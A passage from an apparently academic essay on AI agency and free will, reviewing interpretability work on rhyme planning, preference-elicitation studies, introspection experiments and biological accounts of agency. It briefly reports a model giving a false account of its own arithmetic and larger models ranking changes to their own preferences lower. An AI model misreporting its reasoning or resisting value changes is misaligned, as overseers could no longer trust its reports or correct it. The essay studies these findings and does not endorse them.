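Compatibilists think an action can be free if its causes respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this but denies that language models qualify, because statistical correlations govern their output. Output governed by correlations may still respond to reasons, however. If the booking program finds that the friend dislikes chilli, it books the Italian restaurant, but it might well have booked the Thai one if it had found a wheat allergy instead. Keshet's stronger point is that the program does not recognise these as reasons or endorse the result.

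The last objection is that language models can argue well about moral questions. Keshet observes that a model may defend keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two answers or treat either as binding. Many people are inconsistent too, but we can confront someone with what she said last week and expect her to stand by it or take it back. We can't expect this of a model that has no record of the earlier conversation.

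### Choosing between equal options

If two options are equally good, comparing their merits can't settle the choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines someone who could become a philosopher or a trapeze artist and who, after weighing every reason, finds no more reason to choose one than the other. She could go over the reasons again or flip a coin, though a coin flip seems a poor way to choose a career. Or she could decide that her secret love of sequins will count as her reason to join the circus. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason, because it gets its force from the person's own will.

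Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that creating such reasons is a hallmark of agency and that machines cannot do it. Their main example is a group of neural networks that vote on what a photograph shows. If "dog" and "cat" get the same number of votes, the program can prefer the animal that was more common in the training photographs. It can also average the networks' confidence, or look for the most similar photograph with a known label. If these methods fail, it can use the answer from the network with the lowest number in the code, or draw at random.

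They then imagine two equally good candidates for a job. A human manager may decide that one candidate's membership of a debating club is her reason to hire that person, and she will still endorse that reason afterwards. A program that draws at random has no reason, and one that averages confidence has only found another difference between the candidates, much as a person does by reviewing the evidence again.

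Swanepoel and Corks give a convincing account of how these programs break ties, but their conclusion about machines in general is less convincing. A language model, unlike a classifier that labels photographs, can state a reason. Suppose an agent compares the two applications, finds no difference that matters, and writes "I will let the debating club decide". This sentence becomes part of the text from which the model computes everything it writes next, so it can affect the letter to the other candidate and perhaps the next appointment. The agent has then done something that looks like the manager's decision. Swanepoel and Corks would probably answer that a reason of this kind requires a sense of self, since they end by denying that a being without an "I" can want anything. Their argument would then depend mostly on the sense of self and very little on the tie.

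It is also hard to tell when a person has created a reason. The manager may have picked a candidate on impulse and thought of the debating club a moment later, just as people in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. Chang's view is also disputed. Stone, whom Swanepoel and Corks discuss, holds that someone whose reasons have run out can only decide without reasons. If he is right, the manager's decision is more like the random draw than Chang thinks.

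### A rhyme before its line

Researchers can test whether a language model represents alternatives before it writes. Rhyming verse suits this purpose because the word that has to rhyme comes last in the line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways to write a rhyming line. A model can improvise, picking one word after another and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it can plan, settling on the last word first and writing towards it.

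In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completed a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised its line.

To study the model's internal workings, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of it. This network has 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. They traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible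 last words, "rabbit" and "habit".

The researchers then suppressed Claude's features for "rabbit" at the line break. The model wrote a line that ended in "habit", and the words before it changed too. The comparison with a starving animal disappeared, and the hunger became "a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also helped to produce the word "like", which set up the comparison. When the researchers instead added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, they could make the model end the line with "green". The same intervention had no effect at the other points they tried in the couplet.

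Researchers added the features for "rabbit" or "green" to a model's activations in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line that ended in "night".

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits of these results. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model does not always plan or their tool misses some of its plans. The readable network only approximates the real one. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the couplet is one of these successes. Maar and colleagues note that others cannot fully repeat the experiment because both the model and the tool belong to Anthropic.

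### Rhymes in other models

Researchers have since looked for the same kind of planning in models that anyone can download. They agree that many of these models can rhyme, but disagree on how many plan.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 such models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They measured the average internal activity for lines with one rhyme and for lines with another, then added the difference to the model's activity at a single word or line break. Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had each model fill in the missing word. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words of the second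 line had prepared for it. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning of this kind is universal in language models, even small ones.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context in which the word fits. In their simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to write "an" before "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an" where it should. The two smallest always wrote "a".

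In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched these features off, the model became less likely to write "an". When they multiplied the features by five in cases where the model had failed, the model got the article right far more often. The effect was much weaker when they held all other features fixed, which left only the direct effect of any resemblance between the "accountant" features and the one for "an". The "accountant" features therefore mostly influenced the article through further steps, including features for the choice between "a" and "an".

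In couplets, however, the Qwen models planned little. Steering the larger ones towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line worked about 40% of the time, while the same models rhymed at most about 60% of the time without steering. But the earlier words of the second line did not lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered line and the original one, then steered the model again. It produced the new rhyme equally often after both. They saw signs of short-range planning in only a few couplets, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

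*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain why the studies disagree. One of its tests uses two versions of a first line, identical except that one ends in "fright" and the other in "fear". Ma and Rui copied the model's internal state at a single position from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and checked which rhyme followed. In most models, copying the state at the last word changed the rhyme. Copying the state at the line break did so in only one of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, where it produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of lines. In the other models it almost never worked, even when the researchers copied every layer's state at once.

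Most of these models therefore seem to draw on the earlier word "fright" when they produce a rhyme. If so, steering at that word may change the rhyme without changing any plan, because it changes what the model later draws on. In that case, the steering results of Maar and colleagues are weaker evidence of planning than they appear, though their test with the missing word still supports it. Ma and Rui also found that a decoder could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but in two of the three families the model did not use it there. Their test used only five pairs of lines, so the 63% is rough, but the contrast with the other models is very large.

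Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four small models and found no plan at the line break in any of them. When he added a feature for a rhyme word at the break, one model started the new line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change to match it. One typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the added word "around" but still ends in the poem's own rhyme. He then copied the entire internal state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme, a method that does not depend on readable features. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Claude result, since his models are far smaller.

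Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Ma and Rui found no plan at the line break in a Llama model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, more than twice as many as in Gemma-3-27B. The best evidence for planning a whole line comes from one commercial model and one open one, which is enough to show that language models can plan this way but too little to show that they generally do.

### What a plan adds, and what it does not

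When Claude wrote the line about the rabbit, Lindsey and colleagues had the software take the most probable word at every step, so nothing was drawn at random. The model had still represented two possible endings for the line, and one of them shaped the words that led up to it. Describing the model as drawing words from a probability distribution leaves this out.

The result also fits List's two conditions for causal control fairly well. Without the state that represents "rabbit", the line would have ended differently. When the model was in that state while writing other poems, the line usually ended in "rabbit" too. This kind of evidence was missing in Voyager's case, though here it concerns a rhyme and comes from a different model.

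It is less clear that Claude evaluated its alternatives, as McCarthy's theory requires. The researchers found two candidate words, and suppressing one let the other take over, but they did not find that the model had composed a line for each and compared them. The poem about the moon gives some reason to doubt that it did. "Green" does not rhyme with "light", so a model that checked its candidates against the aim of rhyming should have rejected it, though the intervention may have overridden any such check. Keshet's claim that the model does not evaluate alternatives is too strong, at least in this couplet, if it means that no alternatives were represented. The claim may still be right if it means that the model did not compare them.

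Keshet could accept all of this and keep his main argument, because a plan is not yet a commitment. Someone committed to writing a rhyme will notice when the line goes wrong and try to repair it. The small models in Jacopin's experiment did something a little like this, often returning to the poem's own rhyme after he forced a strange word on them. But a thermostat also returns to its target temperature after someone opens a window. The rhyme experiments do not show whether the model treats the rhyme as a commitment.

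An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a model can take an action as its own. They asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. One path inside the model had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. The researchers suggest that it had learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, separately from how it had learned to add. People also give false accounts of their own choices, so one wrong explanation does not prove that a system can't own its actions. But it does mean that we should not accept a model's statement "I chose this because..." as evidence that it can.

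### After reinforcement learning

Engineers first train a language model on human-written text. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities with the word that actually comes next, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make that word more probable. "Next-word prediction" accurately describes this stage. Many models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a person or a program grades them, and engineers adjust the internal numbers to make answers like the highest-graded ones more probable.

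The two restaurants show what this changes. Suppose the first stage has left "Italian" at 60%, because people write about Italian restaurants more often in such contexts. During reinforcement learning the software happens to draw "Thai", and the booking earns a reward of 1. In a simple version of the method, the score of the drawn word rises and the other score falls, each by

step size × reward × (1 − P(drawn word))

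With a step size of 1, this is 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6. The score for "Italian" was 0.4 ahead and is now 0.8 behind, so its probability drops to 31%. That probability now depends on which bookings earned a reward, so it is no longer an estimate of how often people write "Italian" in such a context. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the network's internal numbers instead of the scores.

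So the description still fits the form of the output, since the model still produces scores from which the software takes one word at a time, but it no longer fits what the scores represent. This weakens the part of Keshet's argument that depends on training. He says that sampling plays no role in training and that the model learns only to continue text written by others. Both statements are true of the first stage of training but not of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own samples. His claims about meaning and ownership do not depend on this difference, since a reward does not obviously make words mean anything to the system that receives it.

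Reinforcement learning may also encourage planning. In the first stage of training, a model that favours "a" where the text has "an" is given the correct word and continues from there. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that models trained this way may therefore face more pressure to plan, but they did not test this. Maar and colleagues found that models rhymed better after being trained to follow instructions. However, the models could have improved at rhyming without planning any further ahead, and such training does not always include reinforcement learning.

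Even if reward shapes what a model writes, the model need not compare anything as it writes, just as a rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it out of habit. McCarthy's baffle test for apes used new settings to rule out such learned responses. Researchers could similarly test a rhyming model on rhymes it had not practised, before and after reinforcement learning, and check whether candidate words at the line break had begun to shape the line.

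## A language model offered options: stable preferences and the role of feeling

A language model can write towards a rhyme without preferring it to another. But a choice has to depend on the agent's own aims, so we also need to know whether a model's selections express preferences and whether those preferences affect its other behavior. Researchers have tried to find out by offering models many pairs of options and checking whether the selections are consistent with one another.

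### Ranking five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The model had to answer "A" or "B" to show which it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first. A model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time and so count as indifferent between them.

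To turn the answers into a ranking, they assumed that each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. This number varies randomly around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If the average for a kayak is 1 higher than for a pet parrot, and the two variances add up to 1, the model should pick the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If the averages are equal, it should pick the kayak half the time.

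Such utilities predicted the answers of larger models better, and larger models also had fewer circular preferences. If someone prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse and a horse to a kayak, their preferences are circular and no ranking can represent them. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did.

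So these models' answers are not random. But a program that always picks the alphabetically first option would also never choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and it would choose the kayak over the parrot without wanting either. The ranking is evidence of a preference only if it affects something besides the answers the researchers used to compute it.

Mazeika and colleagues found some signs that a model's preferences guide its answers. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and compared the reply with the model's ranking of the possible answers. The largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time, whereas a random choice among just four paintings would match it 25% of the time. A simple decoder could also read an outcome's utility from a model's activations, more accurately in larger models. This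 is weaker evidence, because a decoder can find information that a model does not use, as Ma and Rui found with rhymes. To show that these activations lead to the answer, researchers would have to change them and see whether the model picked differently.

### When "no preference" is allowed

From the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that forcing the model to pick a side had influenced this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

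Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how the question is asked. Another explanation is that the model leans slightly towards some countries and the neutral option lets it give the answer people expect. Mazeika and colleagues had remarked that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. Similarly, a passenger may say that any seat suits her but still take the window whenever she has to pick. To find out whether she prefers the window, we can see whether she'd pay a little extra for it.

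The format of the question affected other answers too. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions about values. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. The models also judged 600 pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. When the models had to give reasons before the rating, the ratings changed significantly on three of the six values studied.

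People's answers also depend on wording and order, and the researchers borrowed several of their variations from survey research. Their benchmark measures how much countries differ, not how much people change their answers when someone reverses the list. So the results show that models are unstable, but not that they are less stable than people facing the same changes.

### Giving up points to avoid pain

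Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tested whether models would give something up to avoid a bad outcome. They borrowed the idea from experiments in which animals put up with harsher temperatures for better food. In their game, a model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They told the model to get as many points as possible, but also that picking 3 would cause a momentary feeling of pain. To avoid the pain, the model had to give up at least one point.

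The researchers set the pain at a level from 1 to 10, or described it in words ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another version of the game, picking 2 brought pleasure instead. They ran each prompt 50 times with each of nine models. In a control game with neither pain nor pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time.

On the numerical scale, GPT-4o usually picked 3 when the pain was slight and another number when the pain was severe. Each extra point of pain cut the odds of a 3 to about a fifth. If the model picked 3 half the time at one level of pain, it would pick 3 about 17% of the time one point higher and about 4% of the time two points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each switched in this way at least once, either to avoid pain or to gain pleasure.

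The other models were less flexible. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain, which Keeling and colleagues think may come from safety measures such as training against harmful behaviour. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", objecting that it would not encourage self-harm, but it rarely refused when the pain was "excruciating". Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to collecting points when the pain was "excruciating". Perhaps these two models did not rank "excruciating" as the worst. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but almost never to gain pleasure.

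The models that switched must have taken account of both the points and the severity of the pain. But no pain followed, and the points brought no reward. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that a model might merely represent how pain motivates people and imitate this when the task requires it. A novelist who feels no heat can still work out that a character would drop a hot pan. Keeling and colleagues suggest that researchers could look inside the models for evidence that such a representation motivates the model itself.

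### What models say and what they do

A preference is more credible if an agent both states it and acts on it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for agreement between what several of Anthropic's models said and what they did. They started with three open-ended prompts about what a model would like to discuss or work on, sent each one 100 times, and picked out the most common topics.

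They then built a virtual environment with four rooms off a hallway, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics. Those in the other three contained coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism and belittling remarks, respectively. The researchers shuffled the rooms for every session so that a preference for a particular room would not be mistaken for a preference for a topic. After a tour of all four rooms, the model was free to enter any room and read any letter. In further tests, the researchers added costs and rewards to see whether these changed its behaviour.

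Overall, what the models said they liked matched what they did, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. In a second experiment, the models answered a questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. Their answers changed when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning, although the changes were not simply random. Tagliabue and Dung were mainly interested in welfare and are uncertain whether they measured it.

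The match between words and behaviour is better evidence than either would be alone. It shows that a liking for a topic can guide a model through a series of actions, which answering "A" or "B" does not show. But training might produce both. A model trained to play an assistant who is fond of astronomy would say that it likes astronomy and open the letters about it. Tagliabue and Dung have to assume that the behaviour reflects the model's preferences rather than a tendency to please people. They also grant that their results are not strong evidence of preferences if a preference requires consciousness or a particular internal structure.

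### Declining the options

In most of these experiments, the model had to pick one of the options. People can often decline every option, as Maria could have refused to book her boss's dinner. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model in 2025, describes a test in which the model could choose between tasks or opt out. It tended to opt out of harmful tasks and take on harmless ones.

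Tagliabue and Dung note that Anthropic has also given Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for ending abusive conversations, as part of its research on the models' welfare. Using the tool actually ends the conversation, whereas choosing a kayak in the questionnaire doesn't lead to anyone receiving one. A model with this tool has some control over its work, which the restaurant-booking program seemed to lack.

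However, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that opts out of such tasks may only be doing what its training rewarded. It would be more informative if a model kept opting out of a kind of work that its developers had no reason to discourage, even when it had to give something up to do so.

### Changing a decision for a reason

Stability counts in favour of a preference, but someone who never changes her mind, whatever she learns, isn't choosing well. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) gave language models moral dilemmas and then introduced new facts, such as a personal relationship with someone affected, or social pressure. Porter also prompted the models to look for inconsistencies in their earlier decisions. The temperature was 0, so the models' answers didn't depend on chance.

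The models revised some of their decisions. Porter takes this as evidence of a limited form of free will, on the compatibilist view that an agent is free if it acts on its own values and responds to reasons. The study would count against this conclusion only if the decisions stayed the same whatever the prompts said. Almost any program would pass this test, since almost any program gives different outputs for different inputs. A model that gives in to social pressure would pass too, although we might call this weakness in a person.

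The models Khan and colleagues tested changed their answers when only the order of the options had changed, which is no reason to change a judgement. To show that a model responds to reasons, an experiment would have to vary both the relevant facts and the format, and find that only the facts affect the decision. If the booking program switches restaurants when told that the friend has a wheat allergy, but not when the Thai restaurant is moved to the top of the list, we have some reason to think that the allergy matters to its decision.

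Porter also predicts that a model will feel discomfort when it notices an inconsistency and will correct itself as a result. Yet Porter says in the same paper that these models lack consciousness. A model can detect and correct a contradiction without discomfort, as a spell checker corrects a word, so a revised answer is not evidence of a feeling.

### Whose preferences are they?

A model can acquire a consistent ranking from an outside source. Mazeika and colleagues used a language model to simulate an assembly of citizens with profiles based on US census data, then trained a small Llama model to answer as the assembly would. The training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test questions. The new ranking also somewhat influenced the model's answers to open questions. The model named the top option in the new ranking 30.0% of the time, compared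 with 36.6% for the old ranking.

A consistent ranking does not show where a model's preferences came from. But, as List points out, people do not control everything that shaped their preferences either. If a woman hates waste because her parents taught her to, the dislike is still hers. Likewise, training alone does not show that a preference belongs to the engineers rather than the model.

Harry Frankfurt's question of whether an agent wants to have the preferences it has can make the difference clearer. Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues comes close to testing this. They added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models tended to rank such outcomes lower the more strongly they held the present preference. That looks a little like endorsing one's own values, but the models were again answering a questionnaire, and the researchers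 note that the result does not mean current models actively resist attempts to change them.

People's choices are not perfectly consistent either. In the experiment by Maoz and colleagues, people sometimes went against their own earlier ratings even when the choice determined where the money went, and we would still say they were choosing. A few contradictions therefore do not rule out that a model is choosing, and perfect consistency is not enough to show that it is, as the alphabetical program demonstrates. Consistency helps us tell a preference from noise, but to learn whether an agent has made the preference its own, we need to see what else the preference affects.

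### Whether a model can say why it chose

We should be cautious about the reasons a model gives when asked. Claude gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, and the cover letters raise another problem. If asking for reasons changes the rating, the model may be explaining a rating it would not otherwise have given. Its stated reasons may still be the real ones for that rating, but we can't tell from the text alone.

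In 2025, Anthropic reported experiments on introspection that tested whether a model can notice its own internal states. Researchers added the internal pattern for a concept to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. They knew which concept they had added, so they could check the answer. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept only about a fifth of the time.

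Another of these experiments bears more directly on whether a model can tell its own actions from those of others. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model answered that the word was a mistake. But if the researchers had also added the pattern for that word to the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to say it had meant to write the word. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier state and not only on the text it could read.

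This is some evidence that a model can distinguish what it was about to write from what someone else has written for it. It also means that researchers can make a model claim a word it had not planned, much as people defended a photograph they had not chosen. Noticing a single word is also much easier than knowing the reason for picking one job applicant over another. Tagliabue and Dung have to assume that models can report their own preferences accurately, and these experiments give that assumption only limited support.

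### Does choosing require feeling?

People may use feelings to compare options, but it doesn't follow that every agent has to. Keeling and colleagues describe the idea that pleasure and pain serve people as a common currency. Someone deciding between staying in the cold and climbing a steep hill can compare how unpleasant each would be. This may suggest that nothing without feelings can weigh one option against another. But the chess program weighs a bishop against a pawn by giving each a number of points, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. The models that traded points for less pain either feel something or are another example of weighing without feeling.

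In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues more radically that without experience there is nothing definite to weigh. He uses this argument against List's three conditions for free will, which do not mention experience. MacBride starts from the fact that words can have several meanings. "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond" may be about the desk that stood there or about where the speaker wants to work. He also uses the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit, a part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and nothing the linguist observes decides between these meanings.

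The speaker usually knows what he means. According to MacBride, this is because there is something it is like to think the thought, and this experience fixes the thought's content. On this view, called phenomenal intentionality theory, an agent without experience would be in the linguist's position toward its own thoughts, and its beliefs and desires would have no definite content.

MacBride then applies this to a student Jean-Paul Sartre described, calling him Pierre. Pierre has to decide whether to join the Free French forces in England and avenge his brother or stay with his grieving mother. He can weigh his love for his mother because he knows what it is like to care for her. If he had no experiences, the thought "I love my mother" would have no definite meaning for him. He could not find out which option fitted his desires and would be in permanent "choice paralysis".

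Unclear meaning would probably not lead to paralysis. Suppose nothing settles whether one of the booking program's internal states represents the Italian restaurant or only a brief stage in the restaurant's history. The program will book the same table in either case. An ambiguity can block a decision only if the possible meanings favour different options. The sentence about Thoreau's desk is ambiguous in this way, since only one reading requires a trip to Walden Pond. But a system that acted on that reading would start planning the trip, and this use of its internal state would help show what the state meant.

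MacBride discusses a rival theory on which a state gets its content from its causal connection to the world. He objects that the same rabbit could cause indefinitely many different thoughts. A defender of the theory could answer that a thought's effects also narrow down its content. If so, experience may not be needed to give a thought its content. MacBride accepts that his challenge to List works only if phenomenal intentionality theory is right.

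Language models do not get stuck when they have to pick an option. If MacBride replied that they produce an answer without choosing it, "paralysis" would not describe anything we could observe, and no experiment with options could count for or against his view.

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. In his view, a moral agent must also be able to choose freely and tell right from wrong, and he thinks it reasonable to suppose that both abilities require consciousness. He argues that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

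This is a reason to require consciousness for responsibility, but it does not show that choice requires it. Himma's example of an unfree act is a man who becomes uncontrollably angry because someone has injected him with a drug. The man is conscious but lacks control over his behaviour. Himma accordingly says that someone who chooses freely must at least be the direct cause of what he does, a condition that does not mention experience.

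List distinguishes choice from consciousness because an observer can describe from the outside whether a system has goals, options and control, while consciousness belongs to the system's own point of view. He imagines a being that behaves exactly like a person and satisfies his conditions for free will but experiences nothing. Many philosophers consider such a "zombie" conceivable, though Dennett does not. List accepts that people and other complex animals may have both choice and consciousness, but he considers this a fact about them, not part of what choice means. He also distinguishes free will from the experience of having it, since someone might have that experience and be mistaken.

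This separation is partly a decision about method, because List prefers definitions that assume as little as possible. Such a definition cannot refute someone who thinks that goals themselves require experience. List recognises this and says that choice would require consciousness if someone could show that intentional agency does. MacBride tries to show that, so his disagreement with List is about whether a state can be about something without anyone experiencing it.

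## A bacterium and a robot: the claim that only self-maintaining systems choose

The language models that gave up points to avoid pain had nothing at stake, because no pain followed whatever number they picked. A bacterium, by contrast, starves if it fails to find food. Some philosophers and biologists think having something at stake matters more than whether a system feels anything. They hold that only a system that keeps itself in existence has goals of its own, and that a system without such goals cannot act, let alone choose.

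### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims by turning several thin filaments, each with its own rotary motor. When all the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second. Biologists call this a run. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then starts a new run in a more or less random direction.

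The cell moves towards food by comparing how much there is now with how much there was a few seconds ago. Receptors on its surface bind molecules such as amino acids. The more they bind, the weaker the chemical signal that makes the motors turn clockwise, so a rise in food makes tumbles rarer. Meanwhile, enzymes slowly attach small chemical groups to the receptors, which brings the signal back to its usual level. These groups serve as a record of the earlier food level. If there is more food now, the cell keeps going, and if there isn't, it tumbles about as often as usual.

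That is enough to get it to the food. Suppose the cell swims at 20 micrometres per second along a line, and its runs last 1.3 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it. One run each way takes it 26 micrometres forward and 20 back. Including two tumbles, it gains 6 micrometres in about 2.5 seconds, or roughly its own length every second.

A cleaning robot measures its battery as it works. When the charge falls below 20%, it drives towards an infrared signal from its charger and turns whenever the signal gets weaker. The robot follows much the same rule as the bacterium and reaches its goal more reliably. Anyone who thinks that only the bacterium has the beginnings of agency must therefore base that view on something other than behaviour.

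### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, require three things of an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality). It must be the active source of what it does (interactional asymmetry). And what it does must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself (normativity). They apply these conditions to five cases:

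| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own standard? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother keeps warm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Being the active source does not mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Someone who dives off a cliff also falls in the same way as someone who slips. What the diver did was change the conditions under which her body interacted with the world. Barandiaran and colleagues express this in three equations:

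dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other, so neither has a special role. In the third, the system also changes p, one of the conditions that govern this interaction, at certain times. The diver's muscles change p from standing on rock to falling through air. For the bacterium, p could be the direction its motors turn.

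Normativity requires the possibility of failure. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but a bacterium can fail to find food. The cleaning robot can also fail to find its charger, but Barandiaran and colleagues would object that this is a failure only by the standards of the people who built it or want clean floors.

They make a similar point about individuality. People decide what counts as one robot, for example whether the charger is part of it. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that an artefact has an identity only because someone regards it as one thing. If every agent got its identity this way, each observer would need another observer, without end. Some agents must therefore mark themselves off from their surroundings. A bacterium does so by producing its own membrane and the molecules that produce the membrane.

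Their full definition describes an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on another and enables another, so that any one of them would run down without the others. The agent also adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of these processes going. The bacterium's metabolism powers its motors, the motors take it to food, and the food supplies the metabolism. The robot's wheels and casing last whether or not it finds the charger. If its battery runs flat, someone can recharge it a year later, but nobody can restart a bacterium once its metabolism has broken down.

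### The Kantian whole

The biologist Keith Farnsworth asks for more because he wants to know what free will requires. *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (Farnsworth, 2017) lists five conditions. There must be a definite entity, it must have viable alternatives, and it must be free to take at least two of them. Its will must come from a non-random process inside it, and in similar circumstances it must be able to act otherwise if that process produced a different will.

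Philosophers usually take the definite entity for granted, but Farnsworth thinks today's robots do not qualify as one. He requires a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts each depend for their existence on the whole. In a simple chemical example, molecule A speeds up the reaction that makes molecule B out of raw materials, and B does the same for A. The raw materials come from outside, but the system makes everything else it needs. The Mars rover does not meet this condition, because people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goal. Farnsworth suggests that the rover together with its design team would meet it.

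Farnsworth requires more for choice than being a Kantian whole. The system must also have an internal model of itself that it can use to work out the consequences of each possible response, and it must evaluate these options by its own goal. This is close to the comparison of consequences in McCarthy's theory. *E. coli* has a record of the last few seconds, but nothing in the mechanism described above works out what would happen if it tumbled instead. Farnsworth thinks that some organisms with free will may be quite simple, but expects even these to be able to learn. The bacterium is therefore a better example of having one's own goals than of choosing.

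In *Free Agents* (2023), the neurogeneticist Kevin Mitchell describes how evolution could have led from the agency of single cells to that of humans. Single cells already act in ways that keep them alive. Nervous systems later allowed animals to combine many signals, learn from experience and anticipate the results of different actions. People can also think about their own reasons. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) likewise traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

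In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Mitchell supervised, Potter (2025) counts someone as an agent if they can decide what to do, and control how they do it, for their own purposes or reasons. He thinks agency comes in degrees. For example, someone who steals bread because it is the only way to feed a family has less control over the situation than someone who steals it for fun. He also argues that modern physics does not support determinism, and that a decision can be physically undetermined without being a matter of luck.

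If agency developed gradually, there may never have been a first organism that chose. But an account of how living things came to choose does not show that only living things can. The ability to play chess also arose in self-maintaining organisms, yet Leela plays chess without being one. There are also no widely accepted models of what agency is or how it arises, as the John Templeton Foundation (2023) noted in a report on biological agency.

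### Applying the conditions to language models

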